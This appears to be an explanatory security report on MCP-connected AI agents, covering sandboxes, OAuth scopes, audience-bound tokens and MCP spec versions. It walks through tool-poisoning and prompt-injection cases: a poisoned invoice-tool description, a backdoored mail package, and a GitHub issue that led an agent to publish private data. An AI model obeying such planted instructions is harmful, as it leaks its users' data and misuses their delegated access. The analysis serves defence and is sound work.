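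When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox restricts where commands can write, but they can still read most of the disk. This includes files that hold credentials, unless the user lists those files for protection. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Anthropic also offers a separate program that can confine a single MCP server or the whole agent, but it is still a research preview.

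Cursor has added a setting that addresses the 2025 SSH key experiment fairly directly. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a "workspace" reading limit, under which the agent has to ask before it reads files outside the project, and shell commands in the sandbox cannot read private keys in the usual SSH folder. The default is the looser "system" limit, which leaves those keys readable. Under that default, a command in the sandbox could read a key. Even if the command could not send the key anywhere, its output would go back to the model, which could include the key in a tool call. Cursor's automated Auto-review mode might catch this, since it covers MCP calls as well as shell commands.

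Visual Studio Code gained a sandbox for local MCP servers in its March 2026 releases (GitHub, 2026). Users have to enable it for each server. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* says the editor then approves that server's tool calls automatically, because the server runs in a controlled environment.

Switching off approval and relying on a sandbox instead is questionable. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that approval determines whether an action can run without asking, while sandboxing determines what a process can access. A sandboxed mail server still needs access to the mail service. The sandbox may protect the files on the laptop, but without approval, it won't stop a manipulated agent from sending the wrong email.

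Copilot's command-line version followed with a sandbox in public preview in June 2026. GitHub (2026) said the first release focused on shell commands. Its current documentation also describes local MCP servers running inside the sandbox.

Running an agent in a virtual machine may not contain its local servers. Docker Sandboxes, for example, run coding agents in small virtual machines. But when a user registers a locally packaged MCP server, Docker's software runs it in a container on the host computer, outside the agent's virtual machine. The files the server can reach depend on how that container is set up.

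## How does it reach mail, code hosting and other SaaS applications?

A sandbox on a laptop does little to protect data in a SaaS application, because the application runs on its vendor's computers. A thief who wanted a company's invoices would normally need a password or a flaw in the accounting software. An agent connected to that software already has permission to fetch them, which somebody granted during setup. Under this arrangement, called delegated authority, the agent acts on a person's behalf and the application accepts its requests as that person's own. An attacker who steers the agent, or who writes the code of a tool it uses, can use the same permission without breaking in.

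### What the application can check

The application checks each request, but the check is coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a kind of action, such as making a transfer, from a particular action, such as transferring $100 to Bob. OAuth scopes normally cover only the kind. When a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to say yes or give up on the task. The bank isn't told the intended amount or recipient, or that the user wanted only one transfer. If a poisoned tool gets the agent to send $900 to a stranger, the request carries the same token and passes the same check.

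The researchers simulated such altered requests, and all of them passed. This result was nearly guaranteed, because they changed only details that the scope doesn't cover.

Narrower scopes offer only limited protection. A bank could cap an agent's payments at $500, but the cap would still allow a $499 payment when the user asked for $100. Some amounts, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", can't be known until the task is under way. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can carry exact values, but then every call needs its own authorisation, and people who face many prompts tend to switch on automatic approval.

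Sharma and colleagues propose giving each application the user's original request, so that the application can work out which calls the task implies and ask the user about any others. On a benchmark they built, their system accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. The approach depends on the request being unambiguous and on every application being able to use a language model to interpret it. The second condition is demanding for software such as an accounting package.

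An agent connected to several applications holds permissions in all of them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. These permissions also tend to grow, because new features request more scopes and nobody removes the old ones when a feature is dropped. An attacker gets this combined access by poisoning a tool's description, which works through the agent, but not by poisoning code in a remote server.

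### Whose permission does the agent use?

A company's agent often serves people other than the person who built it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, the builder, or "maker", can have each user sign in to a tool with their own account or let the agent use the maker's credentials for everybody. According to Microsoft's documentation, the second option might let a user retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. If a finance director builds an agent this way and shares it with the department, a poisoned tool can use the director's access whenever a trainee asks the agent a question.

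Microsoft's documentation says that both options are available by default. But Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio defaults to the maker's credentials for a tool's connection. He says that the available connectors reach mail, files, the company directory, customer records and source code. He also says that most organisations grant their agents more access than they realise, but gives no figures.

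Administrators can forbid makers from using their own credentials. This is safer, but the agent then needs a live user to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working.

### The invoice agent

In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team described how a poisoned tool description could cause an agent to leak a company's financial records. In its scenario, analysts on a finance team process suppliers' invoices with an agent that the team made in Copilot Studio. It can call three tools. One reads the approved vendor list in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, another handles Outlook correspondence, and the third, an "invoice enrichment" server run by an outside company, checks vendors' bank details against an external database. The team's service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

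In the first phase, a developer updates the enrichment server. The tool's name and the summary people see stay the same, but the description the model receives now contains an extra instruction among the formatting guidance. The instruction is for the agent to retrieve the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the result to its enrichment call, supposedly to help detect fraud. The finance team had trusted the outside company to keep supplying the tool the team had approved.

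**In phase 2, the agent receives the new description.** Copilot Studio takes the change from the server, and the new text goes live at once unless someone has set up a re-approval step. Without that step, the company's one approval in effect covers everything the server sends later. When Microsoft first added MCP to Copilot Studio, it presented this automatic updating as a benefit because it reduces maintenance and ensures that users always have the latest tools. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, describes a similar feature for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which lets tool updates arrive at run time without anyone republishing the agent. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by July 2026.

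In **phase 3**, an analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent also follows the hidden instruction, collects the invoices and puts the summary into the enrichment call. The analyst trusts the agent to do only what the question requires. Dataverse accepts the query because it comes from the analyst's account, and runs it with the analyst's permissions.

In phase 4, the enrichment server returns a plausible "validated" answer and sends the invoice summary to the attacker. The outgoing call is allowed because the company put this server on its list of permitted destinations when it added the tool. The analyst sees nothing wrong with the answer, and a default configuration may not raise an alert.

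An investigator could check the tool's approval, the analyst's permissions and the list of permitted destinations, and find nothing wrong. The evidence of theft is that the analyst asked about one supplier, but the call carries thirty invoices. No single system in the scenario has to compare the question with the call. Dataverse receives the query without the analyst's question, and the attacker controls the enrichment server that receives the result.

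The attacker in this scenario requests only thirty invoices, but the agent could query anything in Dataverse that the analyst is allowed to see. The agent also has an Outlook connector that the attack never uses. If the maker had connected the database with their own credentials, the limit would have been the maker's access instead of the analyst's.

Microsoft says the pattern exploits a trust boundary that outside tools introduce, not a vulnerability in Copilot itself. That fairly describes where the hostile text comes from, but phase 2 depends on how Copilot Studio handles updates, which is Microsoft's design decision. Microsoft's recommended controls include reviewing changes to descriptions.

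The Hacker News (2026) describes the scenario as an example built to show the pattern, with no named victim. Microsoft says that the techniques behind it were "observed in 2026" against a growing range of company agents, and that it is not disclosing details of any specific affected organisation. This suggests that Microsoft has seen real attempts, but it gives no number, date or account of losses, so its statement is weak evidence of how much harm they did. Microsoft also gives no success rate. The scenario assumes that the model obeys the hidden instruction, which models in Li and Gao's tests often but not always did.

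### The mail tool that kept a copy

A real attack on mail had happened nine months earlier, in September 2025, and it was simpler. The fake Postmark package, postmark-mcp, copied its users' outgoing emails to its author. The author took the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server from GitHub, according to Koi, the security company that found the backdoor. He then published it under the same name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its server on npm at the time, so developers searching there would have found only the imitation.

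Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists the genuine server's four tools, which send an email, send an email from a template, list the templates and report delivery statistics. The backdoor in version 1.0.16 of the copy was a single line of code that put the address of the copy's author in the blind-copy (BCC) field of every email the server sent.

The attack relied entirely on delegated authority. Users had connected the package to their own Postmark accounts so that it could send mail, and it did. Blind copies are an ordinary feature of email and the request came with a valid credential, so Postmark had no obvious reason to refuse it. Postmark says its service was unaffected. The intended recipients would not have noticed anything either, since they cannot see a blind copy.

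Approval prompts would not have helped against the fake Postmark server, because it added another address in its own code after receiving the call from the host. A user who read every prompt in full would have seen the right recipient and the right text. In Invariant Labs' redirected-email experiment, the wrong address appeared in the tool's inputs, where a careful user could have caught it.

The incident involved no bad instructions to the model and no decision by the model. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records malicious code that appeared in version 1.0.16 and extracted email data through blind copies. Some accounts nevertheless describe the incident as if the model had been given bad instructions. Even Koi's report, which identifies the line of code, says that if a tool "says" to copy everything to a random address, the AI does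 that too.

The line copied only outgoing messages that passed through the package, but other retellings exaggerate what it could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that it allowed the server to reset passwords and gave it access to all emails. Some of the copied messages could have been password-reset emails, which businesses commonly send through Postmark, and a copied reset link might let a thief into somebody's account. But a company whose website sent its reset emails directly through Postmark would not have exposed them by letting an agent send newsletters with the fake server.

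The author could also have taken keys and files from the machines that ran his code, but Semgrep notes that this package stole no secrets.

### How many emails did it copy?

Koi estimated that the package was copying between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It called the figure a guess and showed the calculation and assumptions behind it.

| Step | Koi's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
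| Downloads per week | 1,500 | Download count |
| Share in active use | 20% | Assumption |
| Organisations affected | 300 | 20% of 1,500, with each active download counted as one organisation |
| Emails per organisation per day | 10 to 50 | Assumption |
| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | 300 multiplied by 10 and by 50 |

The download count is the only measured number. The Hacker News reports that the package had 1,643 downloads in total, so the "1,500 downloads every single week" in Koi's report were nearly all the downloads it ever had.

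According to The Hacker News, the author uploaded the package on September 15, 2025 and released the malicious version on September 17. By these dates, all fifteen clean versions came out within about two days, whereas Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. The clean versions can't have earned much trust through long use, but a version number like 1.0.15 makes a package look well maintained, and the author had a genuine-looking GitHub profile and 31 other packages on npm.

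The number of downloads is also a poor measure of the number of organisations using the package. One developer or automated build system can download a package several times, and some of the 1,643 downloads must have been of clean versions. If 5% of the weekly downloads were in active use instead of 20%, the same method would give 75 organisations and between 750 and 3,750 emails a day.

The number of emails per organisation is just as uncertain. A developer trying out the package may have sent only two test messages, while a single company sending a newsletter could have exceeded Koi's upper figure by itself. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly applied the 20% to "15,000 users", which would make 3,000 organisations, but still gave the total as 300.

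Neither Koi nor Postmark published a count of stolen emails or named a victim, but a working backdoor was available to install from npm, a public registry. The package's author deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed stayed on users' machines and could keep forwarding mail.

### The public issue and the private repositories

The best-known demonstration against a code-hosting service is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), which showed that a stranger could get private information out of a GitHub account by filing a bug report. The tool was GitHub's own MCP server, which worked correctly throughout. The attack relied on instructions hidden in content rather than a poisoned tool, but it shows how much one connection to a SaaS application can expose.

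The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository, a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. Anyone can open an "issue", usually a bug report or a request, on a public repository. The researchers filed one with instructions for the agent to publish more about the game's author. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to a repository's files) on the public repository, where anybody could read it. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

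By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The attack depends on users approving tool calls without checking them, since anyone who read the pull request first would have had a good chance of noticing that it contained their salary.

heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could open the private repositories because the server works through the user's account. The agent had no more access than its owner, but the owner had asked only for help with a public game. A single connection to GitHub gave the agent what Willison's commentary, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

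A poisoned version of the GitHub server would have had at least this much reach, because it would hold the same token. Its code could use the token to read the private repositories without waiting for the user to ask about an issue.

### How much one token opens

The damage in the GitHub demonstration depended heavily on the type of token. GitHub has two types of personal access token, which users create for programs that act on their behalf. According to GitHub's documentation, a "classic" token can access every repository its owner can, including those of the organisations the owner belongs to. Its scopes limit what a program can do, but not which repositories it can access. The owner can limit a "fine-grained" token to chosen repositories and give it narrower permissions.

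With a fine-grained token for the Pac-Man repository alone, the agent would still have read the hostile issue, might still have followed its instructions, and could still have opened a pull request. But it could not have read any private repositories, so it could have leaked only public information from GitHub.

GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they can't yet do everything that classic tokens can. For example, they don't let users contribute to public repositories where they are not members, or work in several organisations at once. People who contribute to many open-source projects are therefore among those most likely to need a broad classic token, and they also read a lot of text from strangers.

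GitHub has since changed its MCP server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible text from issues and pull requests. It also added an optional "lockdown" mode that withholds content in public repositories if the person who wrote it lacks permission to change the code. In January, GitHub (2026) began hiding tools that a classic token's scopes don't allow.

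Most of these changes would have made little difference to the demonstration. A salary is not a credential, and the researchers' issue was in ordinary, readable text. Hiding unusable tools doesn't reduce the number of repositories a token can open. Lockdown mode addresses the problem much more directly, because the issue came from an outsider. But it also keeps outsiders' genuine bug reports from the agent, which are a large part of what a public issue tracker is for. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, a news report on the demonstration, called the idea "interesting but crude" when it was still a proposal.

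Even a careful administrator can struggle to identify the smallest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Xu defines the footprint of a set of permissions as every operation that at least one of them allows. A set is sufficient if its footprint covers the task. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set's footprint fits strictly inside its own.

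About 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data such as mail and Teams messages, had at least two minimal footprints, neither of which contained the other. For Google's services the figure was 3.2%. The minimal footprints for a single task could differ greatly in size.

| Task | Operations allowed by the narrower option | Operations allowed by the wider option |
|---|---|---|
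| Edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel | 6 | 265 |
| List and create OAuth permission grants in Microsoft Graph | 11 | 355 |
| Manage projects in Firebase, Google's app-building service | 248 | 12,247 |

An option with 265 operations can count as minimal even when another has only 6, because the larger set leaves out at least one of those 6. With the smaller option, a poisoned tool could take a few actions on messages. With the larger one, it could reach a sizeable part of the service. Microsoft's own privilege rating does not always reflect such gaps. For example, it puts both options for OAuth permission grants at level 4 on a four-level scale.

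Which permission is safer for an agent sometimes depends on whether data theft or sabotage is the greater concern. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent could have a BigQuery permission that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Or it could have a general read-only permission for Google's cloud that allows 565 operations, of which Xu counts only 61 as making changes. The BigQuery permission would give an attacker fewer places to look for data but more ways to change things.

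Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the 30% does not measure how often real agents face such a choice. Xu also gave the choice to six AI models. When they saw nothing but the names of the permissions, as an agent in real use would when asking for a scope, they picked the option that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations each option allowed, this rose to 79.9%.

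## Can it reach tokens, accounts and identity services?

Narrow scopes limit what anybody can do with a token. The harm also depends on who holds the token and whether they can use it to reach a whole account. Reports of AI security incidents often merge four outcomes that differ in how far the attacker gets and how long they can keep access.

An attacker can misuse a token without obtaining it, either by steering an agent into using a token it already has or by writing tool code that does so. They usually lose this ability when the user removes the tool. An attacker who steals a token can use it from another computer until it expires or somebody revokes it, but only for what its scopes allow. An attacker who takes over an account can sign in as its owner, open every application that accepts that sign-in, and approve new tokens. Compromising the identity service itself is the most serious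 outcome, because someone with administrative control of it can create accounts and reset other people's passwords.

The fake Postmark package is a real case of tool poisoning, and Invariant Labs' experiments with poisoned descriptions are the best-known demonstrations. Both are evidence for only the first two outcomes.

| Outcome | Fake Postmark package | Invariant Labs' experiments |
|---|---|---|
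| Misusing a token or other access | Yes, to copy outgoing emails | Yes, to redirect emails and WhatsApp messages |
| Stealing a token or key | No | Yes, a configuration file and an SSH key |
| Taking over an account | Not reported | No |
| Compromising an identity service | Not reported | No |

Forever Security's researchers captured a coding agent's login token, but they used a planted instruction file, not a poisoned tool. Microsoft's invoice scenario stops at misuse. None of these cases is evidence that tool poisoning has led to an account takeover or the compromise of an identity service. A victim might not publish such an attack or trace it to a tool, but a claim that one has happened still needs a case to support it.

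### How an audience-bound token works

Suppose an employee connects an agent to two remote MCP servers, one for meeting notes and one for payroll. Both accept tokens from the company's authorization server. The notes server is poisoned. It receives a token with every request from the agent and can present that token to the payroll server. If the payroll server checks only that the token is genuine and current, it will return the employee's payslips.

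Audience binding prevents this by recording in the token which server it is for. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the process would go like this:

1. The client sends the notes server a request without a token. The notes server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server.
2. The client opens the sign-in page in the employee's browser and names the notes server as the place where it will use the token.
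3. The employee approves, and the authorization server issues a token with the notes server as its "audience".
4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the notes server, which checks the audience each time.
5. If the notes server tries the token at the payroll server, the payroll server sees the wrong audience and rejects it.

The authorization server establishes who the user is and what they have granted. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says the MCP server must still check the token's audience, enforce its scopes and apply the server's own rules.

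MCP introduced this requirement in June 2025 "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens", according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A malicious server still receives a token for its own use, but other servers should refuse that token.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that binding works only if the authorization server supports it. The client has to name the intended server either way, but an authorization server that ignores the name may issue a token without a specific audience. A payroll server that didn't follow the rules would accept this token instead of rejecting it, and the notes server's author could then read the payslips.

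Binding doesn't stop a thief from copying the payroll token from the employee's laptop and using it at the payroll server, where the requests will look legitimate.

Binding also does not stop an agent from misusing a token it legitimately holds. The poisoned notes server could supply a tool description that gets the agent to fetch the payslips and include them in its next call to the notes server. The payroll server would receive the right token from the right client, so the audience check would pass. The notes server would then have the payslips without ever obtaining the payroll token.

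### Why passing tokens through defeats this

Many MCP servers give access to another service, such as a file store. The easiest way to build one is to have it forward the client's token to that service. This is called token passthrough, and MCP's rules have explicitly forbidden it since the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Token passthrough works only if the file store accepts a token issued for the MCP server, or the MCP server accepts one issued for the file store. Either way, one of them skips the audience check, and that service may also accept tokens that an attacker collected elsewhere.

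The client's token now works directly at the file store, so anyone who steals it can bypass the MCP server and any limits or monitoring there. Current Model Context Protocol guidance also warns about misleading logs. The file store may record requests under an identity other than the MCP server's, even though that server forwarded them, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

Glama's *ADR-005* is a design record for an MCP server that connects agents to Nextcloud, a file-sharing and collaboration program. The server passed its own tokens straight to Nextcloud, which its developers classified as a critical vulnerability. They planned two replacements. By default, each token would name both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences. Optionally, the server would instead exchange the token it received for a separate Nextcloud token.

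The optional exchange method is safer because the client's token doesn't work at Nextcloud, whereas a thief could use a token with two audiences there directly. The exchange method also fits better with the July 2026 rules, which require a separate token for the service behind the server. However, neither method contains a poisoned server. Under the exchange method, its code could still obtain the Nextcloud token and use it for whatever that token permits.

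### Why long-lived keys are worse

Some servers rely on a fixed key that the user copies from a service's website. Such a key often has no expiry date. A stolen one-hour access token stops working within an hour, but a stolen key may still work a year later unless somebody notices and replaces it.

The July 2026 rules recommend short-lived access tokens for this reason. They are stricter about refresh tokens. For programs that can't securely store a secret of their own, such as most desktop applications, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the program uses it, so a thief and the real client can't both keep using the same one.

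MCP's authorization rules are for servers that communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, so they don't apply to most local servers, which normally exchange text directly with the host on the same machine. The specification recommends that these servers take their credentials from their environment, the settings they receive when they start. Those settings could contain a short-lived token, but Trail of Bits often found long-term keys stored in plain text. So local servers, whose code can open the user's files, are also the most likely to depend on a key that doesn't expire.

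### Five versions of MCP's rules

MCP began without any authorization rules and added them in stages.

| Version | Main rules on authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core specification |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 framework for remote servers, with a token on every request |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server, and a ban on passthrough |
| November 2025 | Permissions requested in steps, and a new way for clients to identify themselves |
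| July 2026 | Checks on which authorization server replied, and an end to sessions |

In its first version, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) let clients and servers negotiate their own authorization arrangements. The March 2025 version added the OAuth 2.1 framework but didn't yet require clients to name the server each token was for. An MCP server could also issue the tokens it accepted, and if it connected users to another company's service, it held that company's tokens too. A poisoned server of this kind would have controlled the other company's tokens and both the issuing and checking of its own.

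The June 2025 version classed the MCP server as a "resource server", which accepts tokens, and gave the job of issuing them to a separate authorization server. The same organisation can still run both.

Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the main November 2025 changes, which concerned how clients ask for access. A client should start with the scopes needed for basic functions and ask for more when a server refuses a request. This sensibly keeps tokens narrow at the start, but they can still grow. Under the July 2026 version, a client that needs another scope requests it together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. After a few months of varied work, its token may be nearly as broad as if the client had asked for everything on the first day.

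A client also has to identify itself to the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends that, when the client and server have no earlier relationship, the client use a document that its maker publishes at a web address. This method replaces dynamic registration, in which any client could sign itself up automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dynamic registration as deprecated, which means it still works but new software should avoid it.

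Dynamic registration contributed to the narrower "confused deputy" flaw described in MCP's guidance. An attacker registers a client with a go-between server, then sends a link to someone who has already approved that server's access to another service. The victim's browser has a cookie recording the earlier approval, so the service skips the consent screen and the attacker can obtain a token. Go-between servers that still support dynamic registration remain at risk unless they ask for consent for each client.

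The July 2026 version also addresses "mix-up" attacks. When a client uses several authorization servers, an attacker who controls one can try to make the client send it a sign-in code issued by a legitimate one. A poisoned MCP server could help, because the MCP server specifies which authorization server the client should use. The client must now record the authorization server's identity before the user signs in, then compare it with the identity in the reply. However, the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their identity. If a server omits it and hasn't advertised support for including it, the client continues without the check. The next revision will probably require servers to include it.

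Authorization as a whole has been optional since March 2025, so a "must" in these rules binds only developers who choose to support it. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a study of MCP software kits, found that the specification had made many constraints optional to suit different agents, and that this led to kits that are easy to misuse. Developers also take time to adopt new rules. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version.

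### Does the latest version shift security to developers?

In September, Kale (2026) argued on the technology news site VentureBeat that the July version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines that run their software. The article's headline, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, refers to a change in how servers remember earlier requests.

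Before the July version, a server could give a client a session ID that linked the client's requests. The July version removed these sessions. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now issues a "handle" for it, and the agent includes the handle as an ordinary tool input in later calls. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, describes handles as something "that the model carries".

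Kale argues that anyone who can insert or read a handle can exploit it, and calls a planted handle "a valid credential". Backslash Security says the protocol validated session IDs centrally and tied them to a user or connection, whereas handles have no built-in binding.

The earlier Model Context Protocol specifications show that sessions were never a central security check, so the July 2026 version could not have removed one. The March 2025 version already required a token with every request, even within one session. The security guidance published with the June 2025 version banned servers from using sessions for authentication. It recommended tying session IDs to users, but left this to server developers. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) adds that under the November 2025 version, developers could choose whether to assign session IDs at all.

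Under the current guidance, servers also must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and they should tie each handle to the user who received it. If a shop does this, a customer who presents someone else's cart ID gets an error. Kale's headline is accurate only for servers that ignore the guidance, though there may well be many of them.

The July version weakens two protections. Session IDs were sent in a request header, outside the tool inputs, but handles are in the model's context, where a poisoned description can affect how the agent uses them. Servers also had to make session IDs unpredictable, while the guidance only recommends this for handles.

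Tying handles to users also can't prevent every misuse. If a customer has two open orders, a poisoned tool could get the agent to cancel the wrong one. The server would receive a valid token and a handle that belongs to that customer.

Elsewhere, the July version adds requirements to the protocol itself. For example, clients must now check the issuer of a reply and must not reuse credentials with a different authorization server. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, made much the same argument as Kale before the release, but it also lists risks that the new version reduces, including session hijacking and unexpected prompts from servers. It lists weak authentication as well, crediting the new version's strict OAuth 2.1 requirements, although MCP had required OAuth 2.1 since March 2025 for implementations that support authorization. The three researchers work for Akamai,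 which sells security products for MCP and so has an interest in customers seeing gaps in the protocol's security.

Kale and Akamai are right that most of the burden falls on developers, but that was also true before July. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* is more careful in its criticism. It supports the sign-in changes but notes that the specification still doesn't cover agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation or audit.

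### The Vercel breach

In April 2026 an attacker used an AI tool's access to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications. The attack is a good public example of what an attacker can reach through an AI tool's account permissions, although it did not involve a poisoned tool.

A Vercel employee used Context.ai, which SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) describes as a cloud platform that automates business tasks with AI. The security company Trend Micro traced the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. The malware, Lumma Stealer, collects saved passwords and tokens from infected computers. An earlier version of Trend Micro's analysis had put the start at around June 2024. The correction shortens the time between the first intrusion and its disclosure from almost two years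 to about two months.

The attacker then used Context.ai's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace, the service that handles mail, documents and sign-in for many companies. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These settings, which a website reads when it runs, often include database passwords and keys for other services.

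Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it later. The attacker decrypted variables that were not marked this way. Check Point's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reports that the attacker also had access to employee information and internal logs.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts, but published no total. It also found some compromised customer accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. If the attacker had altered one, every developer who installed it could have been attacked too. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026.

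The breach involved stolen tokens and the takeover of an employee's Google Workspace account. Vercel calls it an "individual" account, and its bulletin doesn't report a compromise of Google's identity service or administrative control over the company's whole Workspace. One ordinary account was still enough to reach customers' secrets, because it gave access to the employee's Vercel account.

The step from the tokens to the account is the least clear. A thief can't type an OAuth token into a sign-in page. Vercel's bulletin doesn't list the scopes that the employee had granted to Context.ai or explain how the attacker used this access to take control of the account. Readers therefore can't tell from the bulletin whether narrower scopes would have stopped the attack at that point.

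Audience binding probably wouldn't have helped, because the tokens were for Google Workspace and the attacker used them there. The published account includes no planted instruction or altered tool, so this was vendor credential theft. But if the developer of an AI tool with the same permissions turned hostile, they would already have the same tokens, without needing malware. Vercel says the compromise of Context.ai's Google app may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

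### Giving the agent its own identity

A company can give an agent its own identity, with separate permissions and credentials, so it doesn't have to use a person's account. The March 2025 version of MCP already allowed for this. Its example is an agent that checks the inventory at a particular shop and doesn't need to impersonate an employee.

If a poisoned tool took control of the inventory agent, the tool's author could learn what was in stock but couldn't read an employee's mail, because the agent wouldn't have a mailbox. The company could disable the agent without locking anyone out of their own account, and investigators could tell the agent's actions from a person's. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* warns that this distinction disappears when an agent forwards a user's token to other services, and that an attacker who compromises the agent can then act as that user across all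 of them.

A separate identity does not prevent misuse within the agent's own permissions. If the inventory agent can place orders as well as count stock, a poisoned tool could order a thousand unwanted umbrellas under the agent's name. The logs would correctly record which agent placed the order, but they would not prevent it.

An agent that serves many people can also end up with more access than any of them. Suppose the finance team's invoice agent had its own account and could read every invoice, so that it could answer any analyst's question. A trainee with access to only one supplier's invoices could use the agent to get information from all the others, unless the agent or the database checked who was asking. Copilot Studio agents that run on their maker's credentials have the same problem. It would be safer if the agent could open an invoice only when both it and the analyst were allowed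 to see it. The MCP specification doesn't cover delegation, so companies have to design such a check themselves.

The agent also needs a credential to prove its identity. If this is a long-lived key on a laptop, a poisoned local server may be able to copy it and act as the agent from anywhere. For some jobs, a separate identity barely reduces what a poisoned tool can reach, because the agent still needs the same access. An assistant that answers its owner's email, for example, needs access to the owner's mailbox whichever identity it uses.

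Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes a feature called Cross App Access, which moves authorization from the individual employee to the organisation. Parecki (2026) reported in July that an MCP extension for employer-managed authorization was in beta testing with Claude and Okta, an identity company. Central approval can keep an employee from connecting an outside AI tool that the company has never reviewed. It offers much less protection if the company approves the tool and malware later infects the vendor's computers.

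## How does a compromise pass from one system to the next?

The attacker in the Vercel breach started from an AI vendor's infected computer and used what they obtained from each system to get into the next, eventually reaching secrets belonging to Vercel's customers. A poisoned tool can start the same kind of chain. The compromise can spread through the agent's context, stored credentials or software updates, and a defence that closes one of these routes may leave the others open.

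### Through the agent's context

An agent's tools aren't directly connected, but a compromise can pass between them through the model, which reads one tool's output before it writes the next tool's input. Slides from MCP DevSummit Mumbai, a developers' conference, describe an agent that can read wiki pages and post comments. Someone plants an instruction on a page, the reading tool returns the page word for word, and the agent uses the other tool to post a comment. Both tools work as their developers intended, and the fault lies in their combination, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time won't find it.

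For a poisoned tool to compromise another system, the attacker's text has to enter the model's context and the model has to act on it. The agent also needs another tool that can do what the text asks, with permission to do it, and the call must go through without anyone stopping it. Invariant Labs' demonstration, which redirected emails, met all these conditions even though the poisoned arithmetic tool never ran.

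Removing the poisoned tool normally ends this kind of spread, apart from lasting changes such as an altered settings file. But the NSA warns that when contexts last a long time or overlap, material from one task can leak into another.

### Through stored credentials

A compromise can spread when one system stores a credential that gives access to another. Invariant Labs' adding tool obtained an SSH key from a laptop, and a key like that can give access to remote computers the agent has never used. The attacker must be able to read the credential and use it while it is still valid. The other system must accept it from anyone who presents it, and its permissions must cover something the attacker wants.

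Placeholders, short token lifetimes and audience binding each counter one of these conditions, but none of them helps protect an ordinary long-lived key stored in a plain text file.

### Through updates

An update can carry a malicious change to machines the attacker knows nothing about. For this to work, the attacker must be able to publish under a name people already trust, the machines must fetch the new version without anyone checking it, and the code must run before somebody withdraws the update.

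A malicious change may arrive in a package the user has never heard of. Developers build MCP servers on other people's packages, which in turn depend on others, and installing the server installs all of them. A package installed this way is called a transitive dependency.

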